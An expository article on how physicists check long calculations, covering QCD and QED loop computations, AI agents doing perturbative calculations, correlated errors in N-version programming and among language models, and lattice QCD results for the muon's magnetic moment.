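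The last two groups handled the hardest part, the five-loop integrals, differently. Once Herzog and colleagues had subtracted the infinities of the smaller loops, the remaining infinity did not depend on where momentum entered a diagram. They could therefore move the entry point to make one loop easy, which left a four-loop integral that they already had a program to solve. Luthe and colleagues gave every line in a diagram the same artificial mass, so that the five-loop integrals depended only on that mass. They used their own programs to reduce these to master integrals, calculated the master integrals to high precision and inferred the exact values.

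Both groups got the same long formula, whose first coefficient is 8,296,235/3,888. Luthe and colleagues knew the earlier answer by the time they finished, so the comparison was not blind. Still, two unrelated methods seem unlikely to give the same dozens of exact fractions unless both were right. Another calculation soon afterwards included all powers of ξ, which Herzog and colleagues had been unable to do.

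An experiment would probably never have revealed a mistake in the five-loop term, because that term changes the beta function by less than two parts in 100,000 at the energies where physicists usually quote the strength of the strong force.

The first group's answer had also failed to meet some theoretical expectations, according to Herzog and colleagues, yet it turned out to be correct. Gauge independence follows from the theory itself, but some other expected properties rest on weaker arguments. When a result lacks one of these other properties, the expectation may be wrong rather than the result.

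### A formula guessed by GPT-5.2

In February 2026, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues published *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, which gives a formula that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had guessed for certain amplitudes, the numbers from which physicists calculate the probabilities of different outcomes when gluons collide. The Feynman diagrams for these amplitudes have no loops, but their number grows faster than exponentially with the number of gluons. Guevara and colleagues showed that amplitudes of this type, which physicists had often assumed were zero, are nonzero for some special momenta, which are possible in a spacetime with two time directions.

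The general expression for six gluons already had 32 terms. Within one range of momenta, the expressions for three to six gluons simplified to short products. From these, GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured that the amplitude for any number n of gluons in that range is a product of n − 2 factors, each equal to −1, 0 or 1.

A pattern that holds up to six gluons may fail at seven, so Guevara and colleagues tested the formula against conditions that apply for any number of gluons, n. Weinberg's soft theorem requires that as one gluon's energy goes to zero, the amplitude becomes the amplitude for the other n − 1 gluons times a known factor. The formula clearly satisfies this when the gluon is the last one, because the last factor in its product is the one the theorem requires. Another condition is that if one gluon is replaced with a photon-like particle, which does not interact with gluons, the amplitudes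 for all its possible positions among the others must add up to zero.

A wrong formula could conceivably meet these conditions too. The Berends–Giele recursion, which builds larger amplitudes from smaller ones and is equivalent to adding up all the diagrams, was the more decisive test. An internal OpenAI model proved the formula correct, and the physicists used the recursion to check the solution by hand.

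OpenAI's announcement called the model's argument a "formal proof". Huschenbeth (2026), in *OpenAI Result in Theoretical Physics*, asked other Lean users whether this meant a machine-checked proof. They concluded it was most likely an ordinary written proof, since a Lean version would have required formalising a good deal of particle physics first.

### Agents that carry out whole calculations

Erik Lundstrum, a physicist at Columbia University, used Claude for complete one- and two-loop calculations. Lattice simulations of particle decays treat infinities differently from calculations with diagrams, so physicists need conversion factors to combine the two. *Agentic AI for QCD perturbation theory* (Lundstrum, 2026) describes splitting the work into small pieces of code that could each be tested separately. For one piece, Lundstrum worked several examples by hand and required Claude's program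 to reproduce them.

The first calculation had only 12 diagrams. Lundstrum applied four checks to the combined result:

- One pole should depend on the gauge in the way that theory predicts for the quark field.
- Certain terms that depend on the quarks' momenta should have no poles.
- After correction for the quark field, the other poles should not depend on the gauge.
- The poles should match published values.

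Each check exposed a problem. Claude had made wrong assumptions where the instructions were not strict enough. For example, some steps used four dimensions and others 4 − 2ε, and steps differed in how they handled γ₅, a matrix with no unique definition outside four dimensions. None of the problems was an algebra mistake, which Lundstrum says Claude rarely made. Each of these choices can look reasonable in isolation, so someone who read the code one piece at a time might well have missed the conflict.

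The corrected results agreed at the first comparison with those of a collaborator who had done the same calculation without Claude. This added a lot of assurance, because all four checks tested the poles and could have missed an error in the finite part.

In the two-loop calculation, the terms of the form ln(p²)/ε cancelled and the leading poles matched the one-loop predictions. Lundstrum also checked whether the finite part grew no faster than the square of the charm quark mass. This check failed because Claude had used two different symbols for the mass in different diagrams. After that, the finite parts agreed with published values at zero external momenta.

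In the FeynFacet project, Kang and colleagues gave agents even more of the work. The physicists specified what to calculate and which conventions to use, and agents based on several OpenAI and Anthropic models wrote and ran the programs. The project produced new one-loop results on how a quark's spin carries over from one particle to another in a collision.

The agents did the spin and colour algebra in three separate programs, FeynCalc, FORM and Tracer, and compared the results. The largest case, where two gluons turn into three, has 25 diagrams. The probability depends on products of pairs of diagrams, so each program had to compute 325 products for each arrangement of the spins. Disagreements helped the agents trace mistakes to a particular part of the algebra.

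The three answers are only partly independent. All three programs started from the same list of diagrams, and their output went through the same programs for reducing the integrals and subtracting the infinities, with the same master integrals. A mistake in any of these would have affected all three answers. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this. They also tested the shared parts by reproducing published results for several related processes, but there were no published results to compare with the new ones.

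### An error that passes

A finite error that does not depend on the gauge can pass all the internal checks. Kang and colleagues show how easily one can arise. When they subtract infinities, they multiply a simpler, lowest-order result by 1/ε. In 4 − 2ε dimensions this result has the form B₀ + εB₁, so the product is B₀/ε + B₁, and the B₁ term remains as ε goes to zero. A programmer might reasonably drop εB₁ before multiplying, because it vanishes in four dimensions, and the answer would then be wrong by an amount that depends on B₁.

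Leaving out B₁ does not change the pole B₀/ε, so the poles still cancel. It also does not bring back the gauge parameter ξ, because the lowest-order result is physical and does not depend on the gauge. Kang and colleagues also check how their results change with an arbitrary energy scale used in the subtraction, but B₁ adds the same amount at every scale. Comparing the result with a known limit would reveal the omission only if the missing term did not vanish there. Kang and colleagues deliberately made this omission in one of their proton–proton calculations, and the finite result changed.

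An independent calculation of the finite part would expose the mistake, provided that it did not drop the same term.

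## Independent recalculation and errors that agree

For many results without a certificate or a formal proof, independent recalculation is still the best test available. Agreement between two calculations is weaker evidence when they are more likely to share a mistake, such as omitting the B₁ term.

### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose each of two calculations has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400. With a third such calculation, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 8,000.

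Now suppose that one of those five percentage points comes from a cause that the calculations share, such as a misprint in a formula that everyone copies. The misprint would make every calculation wrong, and without it each would still have about a 4% chance of a separate error. The chance that both calculations are wrong is c + (1 − c)p², where c is the chance of the shared cause and p is the chance of a separate error. Here that comes to 1.16%, almost five times the earlier figure. A third calculation that copies the same formula lowers it only to 1.01%, and adding more such calculations can't bring it below 1%.

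Agreement between two calculations is stronger evidence when the answer is a formula than when it is a yes or no, or a plus or minus sign. Two unrelated slips in a long calculation will almost never produce the same wrong formula, so comparing the formulas exposes them, and the main remaining danger is errors with a shared cause. When there are only two possible answers, any two wrong answers agree, even if the slips behind them are unrelated.

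### The electron's magnetism at five loops

Physicists have long relied on recalculation to get the electron's anomalous magnetic moment right. The first two-loop result contained an error, which two physicists corrected independently in 1957. At five loops, 12,672 diagrams combine into a single coefficient. Tatsumi Aoyama, Masashi Hayakawa, Toichiro Kinoshita and Makiko Nio published the first complete value in 2012. Volkov's *Calculation of the total 10-th order QED contribution* (2024) provided the first complete check.

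Aoyama's group and Volkov agreed on the 6,318 diagrams that contain at least one closed electron loop. For the other 6,354, Aoyama's group had reached 7.604 ± 0.140 by the end of 2020, while Volkov's 2019 calculation gave 6.824 ± 0.089. The gap is 4.7 standard deviations, which chance alone would produce about three times in a million. Volkov repeated the work with a modified method and new code and got 6.857 ± 0.081. His two results combined give 6.828 ± 0.060. The gap remained, and the repeat made it unlikely that bad luck in Volkov's calculation explained it.

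Experiments could not resolve the discrepancy between the calculations, because it changes the predicted magnetic moment by less than half the uncertainty of the best measurement. Physicists had to compare the calculations piece by piece, as Aoyama, Hayakawa and colleagues (2024) did in *Verification of the tenth-Order QED contribution to the anomalous magnetic moment*.

Comparing the two calculations was difficult because their methods differ. Aoyama's group uses a Ward identity to combine the diagrams into 389 integrals, while Volkov evaluated 3,213 diagrams separately. They also subtract infinities differently, which moves finite amounts from one part of the calculation to another. For the first of the 389 parts, Aoyama's group had −0.161 and Volkov had +0.581, and both could be right. Aoyama's group therefore used well-tested results from lower loop orders to calculate what each difference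 should be. For the first part they predicted −0.7385, and the actual difference was −0.7418 ± 0.0063.

None of the 389 parts showed a significant discrepancy, which suggested that both sides had programmed the right integrals. Yet the small differences added up to the whole gap. Almost all of the gap came from 98 diagrams that have exactly one place where the electron emits a photon and reabsorbs it before anything else happens.

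Both sides had estimated their integrals by the Monte Carlo method, which evaluates a function at random points and averages the results. Each estimate has a random error, and random errors partly cancel in a sum. If 98 independent errors each have a standard deviation s, their sum has a standard deviation of √98 × s, or about 10s. A bias in one direction does not cancel. If each estimate is also too high by half of s, which nobody would notice in a single diagram, the sum is too high by 49s, or about five times its standard deviation.

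The actual bias was larger. The differences for the 98 diagrams added up to 0.994 ± 0.073, which is nearly 14 standard deviations from zero, or about 1.4 standard deviations per diagram. The differences for the other 291 totaled −0.21 ± 0.15, but those diagrams contributed most of the uncertainty, so the gap in the overall result looked less extreme.

Aoyama and colleagues recalculated their 98 integrals with 10 to 40 billion sample points each, using about 32 million core-hours. Each new value was consistent with the old one, but 85 of the 98 went down. Without a bias, about half would have gone down, and the chance of 85 or more doing so would be less than one in a trillion. Their total fell by 0.803, to 6.800 ± 0.128, which agrees well with Volkov's 6.828 ± 0.060. They had put less computing into these integrals before because the integrals seemed to converge well.

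Aoyama and colleagues already knew Volkov's answer when they recalculated, and they recomputed only the diagrams that disagreed with it. People who recheck only the unwelcome parts of a result can drift towards agreement even when the other side is wrong. Aoyama and colleagues had little room to do so, because they kept the integrals and the algorithm, made only slight adjustments to the sampling, and published the old and new values side by side. They still do not know what caused the bias in the old numerical integration.

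### A sign that several groups got wrong

In the electron calculation, a disagreement led physicists to a mistake. In a calculation for the muon, several groups agreed on a wrong answer.

Part of the muon's anomalous magnetic moment comes from hadronic light-by-light scattering, in which photons near the muon affect one another through particles that feel the strong force. The largest contribution involves a particle called the neutral pion. By 2001, two groups had calculated this contribution as −5.7 and −5.9, in units of 10⁻¹⁰, and a third had also found a negative value. Meanwhile, an experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory had measured a magnetic moment 2.6 standard deviations from the prediction, and physicists were asking whether unknown particles were responsible.

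The earlier groups had switched to numerical methods early in the calculation, which made their work hard to follow. Knecht and Nyffeler (2001), in *Hadronic light-by-light corrections to the muon g-2*, did more of the calculation with exact formulas and left only a two-dimensional integral for the computer. They got +5.8. When they used an earlier group's simplified description of the pion, they got +5.6, which was the same size as that group's result but had the opposite sign.

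In *Comment on the sign of the pseudoscalar pole contribution*, Hayakawa and Kinoshita describe looking for the mistake in their own work. They first repeated their original steps and got the same negative number. Then they put Knecht and Nyffeler's final formula into their own integration program, which returned the positive number. Both sides were therefore integrating correctly, and the sign must have changed before the integration. Knecht and Nyffeler had done the algebra with a program called REDUCE, and Hayakawa and Kinoshita had used FORM.

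The algebra involves a symbol, ε, with four indices, each standing for a direction in spacetime. It equals +1 or −1, depending on the order of the directions, if all four are different, and 0 otherwise. Four directions have 24 possible orders, so multiplying ε by itself and adding up the results gives 24 terms of size 1. In relativity, time and space count with opposite signs. Each term contains one direction in time and three in space, so it equals −1 and the total should be −24. Hayakawa and Kinoshita had assumed this usual convention, but when they tried the sum in FORM they got +24, because FORM defines ε so that the signs of the directions don't affect the total. When they wrote out the product of the two ε symbols themselves, the result of their full calculation became positive.

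FORM was following its own definition. Kinoshita had used it successfully in other calculations of magnetic moments, but that success was no evidence that he and Hayakawa were handling ε correctly.

Bijnens, Pallante and Prades, who had found −5.9, made a different mistake. They report in *Comment on the Pion Pole Part of the Light-by-Light Contribution* that they had calculated everything twice, independently, and compared the results. Both derivations had the correct sign, but both times they made the same sign mistake in an overall factor when they entered the formula into the integration program. The two results agreed with each other and with the published ones, so they "saw no reason to doubt" them.

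The groups therefore reached the same wrong sign by different routes, which is less of a coincidence than it seems because there are only two signs. Two Lean checkers also accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture because of unrelated faults. A checker's verdict can only be right or wrong, so two wrong verdicts on the same proof must match. The size of the pion contribution could have been almost any number, so the groups' agreement on it was much stronger evidence, and the size turned out to be correct.

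Kinoshita and two other physicists published a positive value in 1985. According to Hayakawa and Kinoshita, it was right by accident, because the calculation had the same problem with ε but a second sign error cancelled it. When Hayakawa and Kinoshita corrected the second error in the 1990s, the answer became wrong. Blokland, Czarnecki and Melnikov, in *Pion pole contribution to hadronic light-by-light scattering and muon anomalous magnetic moment*, call the 1985 calculation correct. Hayakawa and Kinoshita's account is more detailed, and Kinoshita took part in both calculations.

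Blokland and colleagues, who also used FORM but allowed for its convention, confirmed the positive sign with an exact formula. They tested their program on a related effect that has to be positive, because it depends on the rate at which electrons and positrons turn into a pion and a photon, which cannot be negative. The program gave a positive answer. A test like this can expose a wrong convention even if every other group has adopted it.

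Correcting the sign reduced the disagreement with the Brookhaven measurement from 2.6 to 1.6 standard deviations. Physicists have since recalculated light-by-light scattering from experimental data and with lattice QCD. Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues report in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (2025) that this work has nearly halved the uncertainty since their previous review.

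### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Physicists seldom have enough recalculations of one quantity to measure how often errors coincide. Software engineers can get a larger sample by asking many people to write the same program. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

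In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

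The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127 such tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found affected more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. This works in exact arithmetic, but the cosine hardly changes for angles near zero. The cosines of 0 and 0.001 radians differ by only 0.0000005, so a program with limited precision can treat different angles as equal. Several students also tested whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. For points on a line, that angle is 0 degrees if the chosen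 point is at an end and 180 degrees if it is in the middle, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The students had found the same parts of the problem difficult, and Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for any of the common faults they had studied.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticised the experiment's programming process as casual and its 200 acceptance tests as inadequate. They said their own experiments, which used stricter procedures, had produced different results. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' experiments with published failure rates. They added that the critics had counted identical faults without testing whether failures were independent, although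 different faults can make programs fail on the same input. A NASA study of 20 programs, written with a method close to the one the critics recommended, also found that failures were not independent.

The reply is convincing about independence, but it does not show how strongly failures would be correlated in every project. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied, and they did not claim that voting was useless. In their data, voting cut failures from about 700 tests in a million, the average for a single program, to about 40 for a majority of three. Had failures been independent, the individual failure rates imply that a majority of three would have failed on about one test in a million. Anyone who had assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the remaining risk by a factor of almost 40.

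### When AI systems make the same mistake

Writing 27 programs used to be expensive, but AI coding agents can now do it cheaply. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 23 models from several developers. Each model wrote the interceptor program in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

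Using different programming languages did little to stop programs from failing on the same tests. Shape of Code counts 426 tests on which two or more of the Pascal programs failed together, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. Since there were only 429 such tests overall, at least 416 of them must have made two or more programs fail in every language. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

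Across all possible groups of three programs, majority voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than two thirds of the groups had no failures, while the rest averaged about 416, no better than a single program. Someone choosing three programs without knowing the right answers cannot easily tell which kind of group they have.

Language models also share mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

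Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key would also make good models appear to be wrong together, which could partly explain why Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Even so, when Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another, shared mistakes counted as correct, which inflated the scores of models less accurate than the grader.

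Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false statement. If the models accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, the rate at which both do is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false statements. If ρ is 0, both models accept the same false statement 4% of the time. If ρ is 0.36, this rises to 9.8%. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers it to 8.2%, but keeping ρ at 0.36 and reducing each model's error rate to 15% lowers it to 6.8%.

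The correlations in this example come from the study, which covered 15 models with downloadable weights, from five families. Gorbett and colleagues used a simple classifier to read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false statement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A checker from another company is therefore not necessarily better, and its accuracy matters at least as much as who made it.

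A checker can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, it can ask each model separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both statements, they share an error. But if both accept only the false statement, their answers are consistent and the test misses the error.

Asking a model to check its own work is riskier still. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports an experiment in which six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images, without knowing which model had written them. Models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even after the analysis accounted for how lenient each model was and how persuasive each error was.

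*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the human figures come from earlier research. The correlation depends heavily on the questions, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

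A second model can still be useful. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that, on a broad test of knowledge, a model of the same size from another family exposed errors as well as a much stronger one. A stronger checker did better on factual recall questions without answer options. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes a test in which models from different companies reviewed code and analysis that Claude Opus 4.6 had produced with planted errors. By an automatic comparison, even the combined reviews matched only 56.7% of the planted errors.

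Many of these models are weaker than the best ones now available, so the percentages may not hold for those. Agreement between two models deserves less confidence than their separate error rates suggest, so it is better to measure how often both miss the same error, for instance by planting errors, than to multiply those rates. Disagreements are worth investigating because at least one of the models must be wrong.

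### Making a recalculation more independent

People who plan a recalculation can reduce the chance of a shared error in several ways:

- Use a different method. Knecht and Nyffeler's exact formulas avoided the long numerical calculation in which the earlier sign errors had gone unnoticed.
- Choose conventions separately, and test them on a case with a known answer. Hayakawa and Kinoshita could have found their problem years earlier by asking FORM for the sum that should be −24.
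- Write new code, and replace the libraries too where possible. In the 2024 calculation, Volkov used two random-number generators in case one of them introduced a bias.
- For AI systems, use models with different training data. This is hard to arrange, because outsiders often cannot see what a model learned from. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although they knew of no publicly stated link between the two.
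- Keep the first answer hidden until the second is finished. Someone who knows the expected answer may stop looking for mistakes on reaching it, which is one reason some lattice QCD groups analyse their data blind.

The specification of the problem also needs an independent check. Knight and Leveson mention a project in which people wrote two specifications independently and compared them mathematically before anyone wrote the programs. They contrast it with an experiment that used three specification languages but had the same person write all three versions, so the specifications differed only in form.

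Greater independence also makes a disagreement harder to trace. Aoyama's group and Volkov had so few intermediate numbers in common that someone had to derive 389 formulas before they could compare their work in detail. Two groups can avoid some of this trouble by agreeing in advance on a few intermediate quantities to calculate and exchanging the values only after both have finished.

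## How lattice QCD results are validated

Lattice QCD groups have no certificate to check and no exact answer to compare with, so they take other precautions. They compare agreed intermediate quantities, and many hide their own answers from themselves until they finish the analysis. Both precautions mattered in a dispute over the muon's anomalous magnetic moment, in which lattice results overturned a prediction based on decades of collision experiments.

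### From random samples to a prediction

A lattice program averages over random samples of the gluon field, called configurations. It draws each one with probability proportional to exp(−S), where the action S is a number calculated from the field. Quadrupling the number of independent configurations halves the statistical error.

*BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment* (Stokes, Cotellucci et al., 2026) describes a series of such calculations by the Budapest–Marseille–Wuppertal (BMW) collaboration. The finest grid has 128 points in each spatial direction and 192 in time, about 400 million in all, and the group used roughly 5,000 configurations of it.

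The average still describes an artificial world with a grid, a limited size and slightly wrong quark masses. BMW chose quark masses on both sides of the real ones so that it could interpolate to the real values. Most of its simulated boxes were about 6 femtometres (fm) across, compared with roughly 1.7 fm for a proton. The error from the limited size shrinks exponentially as the box grows, and BMW measured it with extra simulations in an 11 fm box.

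Nobody can simulate a grid with zero spacing, so physicists have to extrapolate. Halving the spacing in the same box takes 16 times as many points, which limits how close they can get. Here are three invented but realistic results, each with a statistical uncertainty of 2:

| Grid spacing a (fm) | a² (fm²) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.0144 | 645 |
| 0.08 | 0.0064 | 690 |
| 0.04 | 0.0016 | 705 |

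For many ways of setting up the grid, the main error is proportional to a², where a is the grid spacing. Results plotted against a² should then lie on a straight line, and the answer is the line's value at a² = 0. A line through the results from the two finest grids gives 710. The best-fit line for all three results gives 716, but it misses the middle result by about 5, more than twice that result's uncertainty. Adding an a⁴ term produces a curve that passes through all three points and gives 708.

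The curve's perfect fit means little, because a formula with three adjustable numbers can pass through any three points. BMW therefore required every fit to use at least one more lattice spacing than it had adjustable numbers. With three spacings, only the straight line, which has two adjustable numbers, would qualify, and it fits these points badly. BMW used seven spacings, from 0.13 down to 0.048 fm.

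The group then tried many formulas, some with terms up to a⁶, and left the coarsest grids out of some fits. It gave each fit a weight of

exp[−½(χ² + 2p − n)],

where χ² measures how badly the fit misses the data, p is the number of adjustable numbers and n is the number of data points. The spread among the fits, weighted in this way, became part of the uncertainty.

### What replaces an exact check

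BMW's error budget has five main sources: random sampling, the finite size of the box, the extrapolation to zero lattice spacing, the measured inputs, and the effects of electromagnetism and the small mass difference between up and down quarks. In 2017 the box size was the largest source of error. The 11 fm simulations reduced that error so much that the group had to reduce the other four before the total could fall much further.

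An error budget usually combines its entries by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which assumes the errors are independent. *The hadronic-vacuum-polarization contribution to the muon anomalous magnetic moment* (Alexandrou, Bacchio and colleagues, 2026) reports a statistical uncertainty of 5.5 and a systematic uncertainty of 4.9, which combine to √(5.5² + 4.9²) = 7.4. The calculation treated up and down quarks as having equal masses and left out electromagnetism. Correcting for these simplifications added an uncertainty of 3.4, which raised the total to √(7.4² + 3.4²) = 8.1.

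Groups can look for errors missing from the budget by putting the theory on the grid in different ways. For example, a program can estimate the slope of x³ at x = 1 by comparing the values at 1 and 1 + a, or at 1 − a and 1 + a. With a = 0.1 the two methods give 3.31 and 3.01, and with a = 0.01 they give 3.0301 and 3.0001. Both approach the correct slope, 3, as a shrinks.

The obvious way of putting quarks on a grid produces 16 copies of each, and there are several ways to deal with the copies. BMW uses "staggered" quarks, while Alexandrou and colleagues use "twisted-mass" quarks. The two methods have different errors at any given spacing, so their results should agree only after extrapolation to zero spacing. If they do, neither extrapolation is likely to be badly wrong.

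Lattice calculations also have to reproduce what physicists already know. They take a few measured numbers as inputs, such as the masses of particles called the pion and the kaon, plus one more to convert grid units into femtometres, and then predict other masses. In 2008, for example, a BMW calculation matched the measured masses of the proton and several other particles to within a few per cent.

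Inputs can also introduce errors. In 2020 the BMW collaboration set its length scale using the mass of a particle called the Ω baryon. The group later worried that other states with similar energies could distort the simulated mass. It switched to a number that governs how fast pions decay, analysed it blind and got a consistent scale.

The Flavour Lattice Averaging Group (FLAG), which regularly reviews lattice results, rates calculations on their quark masses, grid spacings and box sizes, and excludes those that fail from its averages. Its top rating for the extrapolation to zero spacing requires at least three spacings, including two below 0.1 fm. The invented results above would earn this rating, although no straight line fits them well. A group that meets the criteria has suitable data but could still analyse it wrongly.

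In a blind analysis, physicists disguise the data so that they can't see how close they are to an expected answer. For its 2024 calculation, the BMW collaboration multiplied the relevant data by unknown random numbers and removed them only when the analysis was final and the paper almost complete. Alexandrou and colleagues added a shift to their data instead. Blinding doesn't help catch mistakes that people would have missed without it.

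### The dispute over the muon

Near a muon, a photon can briefly turn into quarks and antiquarks and back again, an effect called hadronic vacuum polarisation. It contributes about 700 × 10⁻¹⁰ to the muon's anomalous magnetic moment of 11,659,200 × 10⁻¹⁰. That is only 0.006% of the total, but it accounts for nearly all the uncertainty in the prediction. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from light-by-light scattering, the effect whose sign several groups once got wrong.

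For a long time the most precise estimates came from experiments. When an electron and a positron annihilate, they form a photon that can turn into quarks, so the rate at which such collisions produce strongly interacting particles reveals how large the effect on the muon should be. Aliberti and colleagues give the formula as

(αm/3π)² ∫ K(s)R(s)/s² ds,

where m is the muon's mass, s is the square of the collision energy, R(s) is the measured rate relative to a standard one, and K(s) is a known function that varies slowly. Dividing by s² gives low energies the most weight. Collisions that produce two pions supply almost three quarters of the total.

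In 2020 the Muon g−2 Theory Initiative, an international group that publishes a reference prediction, used this method and got 693.1 ± 4.0. The resulting prediction for the magnetic moment was smaller than the measured value. After Fermilab announced its first measurement in April 2021, the gap was 4.2 standard deviations. Physicists usually require five to claim a discovery, but many hoped unknown particles were responsible.

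On the day of Fermilab's announcement, *Nature* published BMW's lattice result of 707.5 ± 5.5, the first lattice value with an uncertainty below 1%. It removed most of the gap. Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Big Quantum Mystery. Now, Old Results Don’t Add Up* reports that when the project began in 2014, lattice predictions were ten times less precise than those based on collisions. The new value was only about two standard deviations above the Theory Initiative's, so the difference could have been due to chance or an error by BMW.

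#### Comparing an easier part first

Other groups needed years to match BMW's precision for the whole quantity, but they could check part of it sooner. A lattice program computes a signal C(t), which shows how strong the effect of quarks created at one moment still is after a time t. The contribution to the muon's anomalous magnetic moment is α² ∫ K(t)C(t) dt, where K(t) is a known function. Physicists express t in femtometres, as the distance light travels in that time.

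For t below about 0.4 fm, the grid distorts the signal in complicated ways. At long times the signal is noisy and sensitive to the size of the box. Both problems are mild between 0.4 and 1.0 fm. In 2018 the RBC and UKQCD collaborations proposed isolating this "window" by multiplying the integrand by

1/(1 + exp[−2(t − 0.4)/Δ]) − 1/(1 + exp[−2(t − 1.0)/Δ]).

This factor is close to 1 inside the window and close to 0 outside it, and Δ sets how gradually it changes at the edges. Physicists can apply equivalent weights to collision data, so both methods give a value for the same window.

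Several lattice groups calculated the window using different ways of representing quarks on the grid. Their results agreed closely and were significantly higher than the values from the collision data. Their agreement made a mistake specific to BMW much less likely, but it did not confirm BMW's total, because the window covers only about a third of that total and leaves out the long times, which are the hardest to calculate.

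The full calculations came later:

| Estimate | Method | Value (units of 10⁻¹⁰) |
|---|---|---|
| Theory Initiative, 2020 | Collision data | 693.1 ± 4.0 |
| BMW, 2020 | Lattice | 707.5 ± 5.5 |
| BMW and DMZ, 2024 | Lattice, plus collision data for long times | 715.1 ± 3.4 |
| Theory Initiative, 2025 | Average of lattice results | 713.2 ± 6.1 |
| Alexandrou and colleagues, 2026 | Lattice | 714.9 ± 8.1 |

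The BMW and DMZ teams worked together on the 2024 calculation, which used collision data for times beyond 2.8 fm. These data contribute less than 5% of the total, and the experiments agree on that contribution. The Mainz and RBC/UKQCD groups confirmed the result with larger uncertainties.

Agreement between blind calculations that use different kinds of quarks is strong evidence, but the calculations are not completely independent. Alexandrou and colleagues had not yet calculated the correction for electromagnetism and unequal quark masses, so they took it from the Theory Initiative's 2025 review. An error in that correction would affect both their total and the Theory Initiative's average.

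Lattice groups also have to check that they are using the same definitions when they compare results. Before that correction, Alexandrou and colleagues had two results, 720.0 and 714.8, because there are two common definitions of a world with equal up and down quark masses. The definitions differ in one input. A group that compared its result with the wrong one could find a false disagreement or miss a real one.

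#### Collision experiments that disagree

In 2023 the CMD-3 experiment in Novosibirsk published a rate of two-pion production well above earlier measurements, including those of its predecessor, CMD-2. Quanta Magazine reports that physicists have searched hard for a mistake in the result and found none. At energies near the ρ, a short-lived particle that decays into two pions, the results of CMD-3 and the Italian experiment KLOE differ by more than five standard deviations, according to *New precise measurement of the e⁺e⁻→π⁺π⁻(γ) cross section with BABAR* (2026).

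CMD-3's data fit the lattice results far better than KLOE's or BaBar's do. The Brighter Side's *Decade-long muon calculation shrinks hope for a fifth force of nature* reports that, for the intermediate window, BMW's latest value is 6.2 standard deviations from one based on KLOE's data. It is 3.5 standard deviations from one based on data from BaBar, an experiment in California, and 1.3 from one based on CMD-3's.

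In the Theory Initiative's 2025 update, Aliberti and colleagues found the experiments too inconsistent to average and saw no scientific reason to discard any of them, so they based the new prediction on lattice results. In units of 10⁻¹⁰, the prediction is 11,659,203.3 ± 6.2. The average of the measurements, including Fermilab's final result of June 2025, is 11,659,207.15 ± 1.45. The difference is 3.8 ± 6.3, so the long-standing discrepancy has disappeared.

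If only the input to the 2025 prediction is changed, to the 2020 value of 693.1 ± 4.0, the gap becomes about 24, or 5.5 standard deviations, which would be enough for physicists to claim a discovery. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2026), from the Fermilab experiment, still calls for an explanation of the conflict between the two methods before anyone makes a firm comparison with theory.

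The disagreement also appears in a smaller effect, which combines vacuum polarisation with a further correction. In *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g−2 from lattice QCD*, Beltran, Conigli and colleagues (2026) found that their lattice value differs by 4.6 standard deviations from collision-based values that exclude CMD-3. This evidence is only partly new, because the smaller effect depends on the same kind of lattice signal and the same collision rates as the main one.

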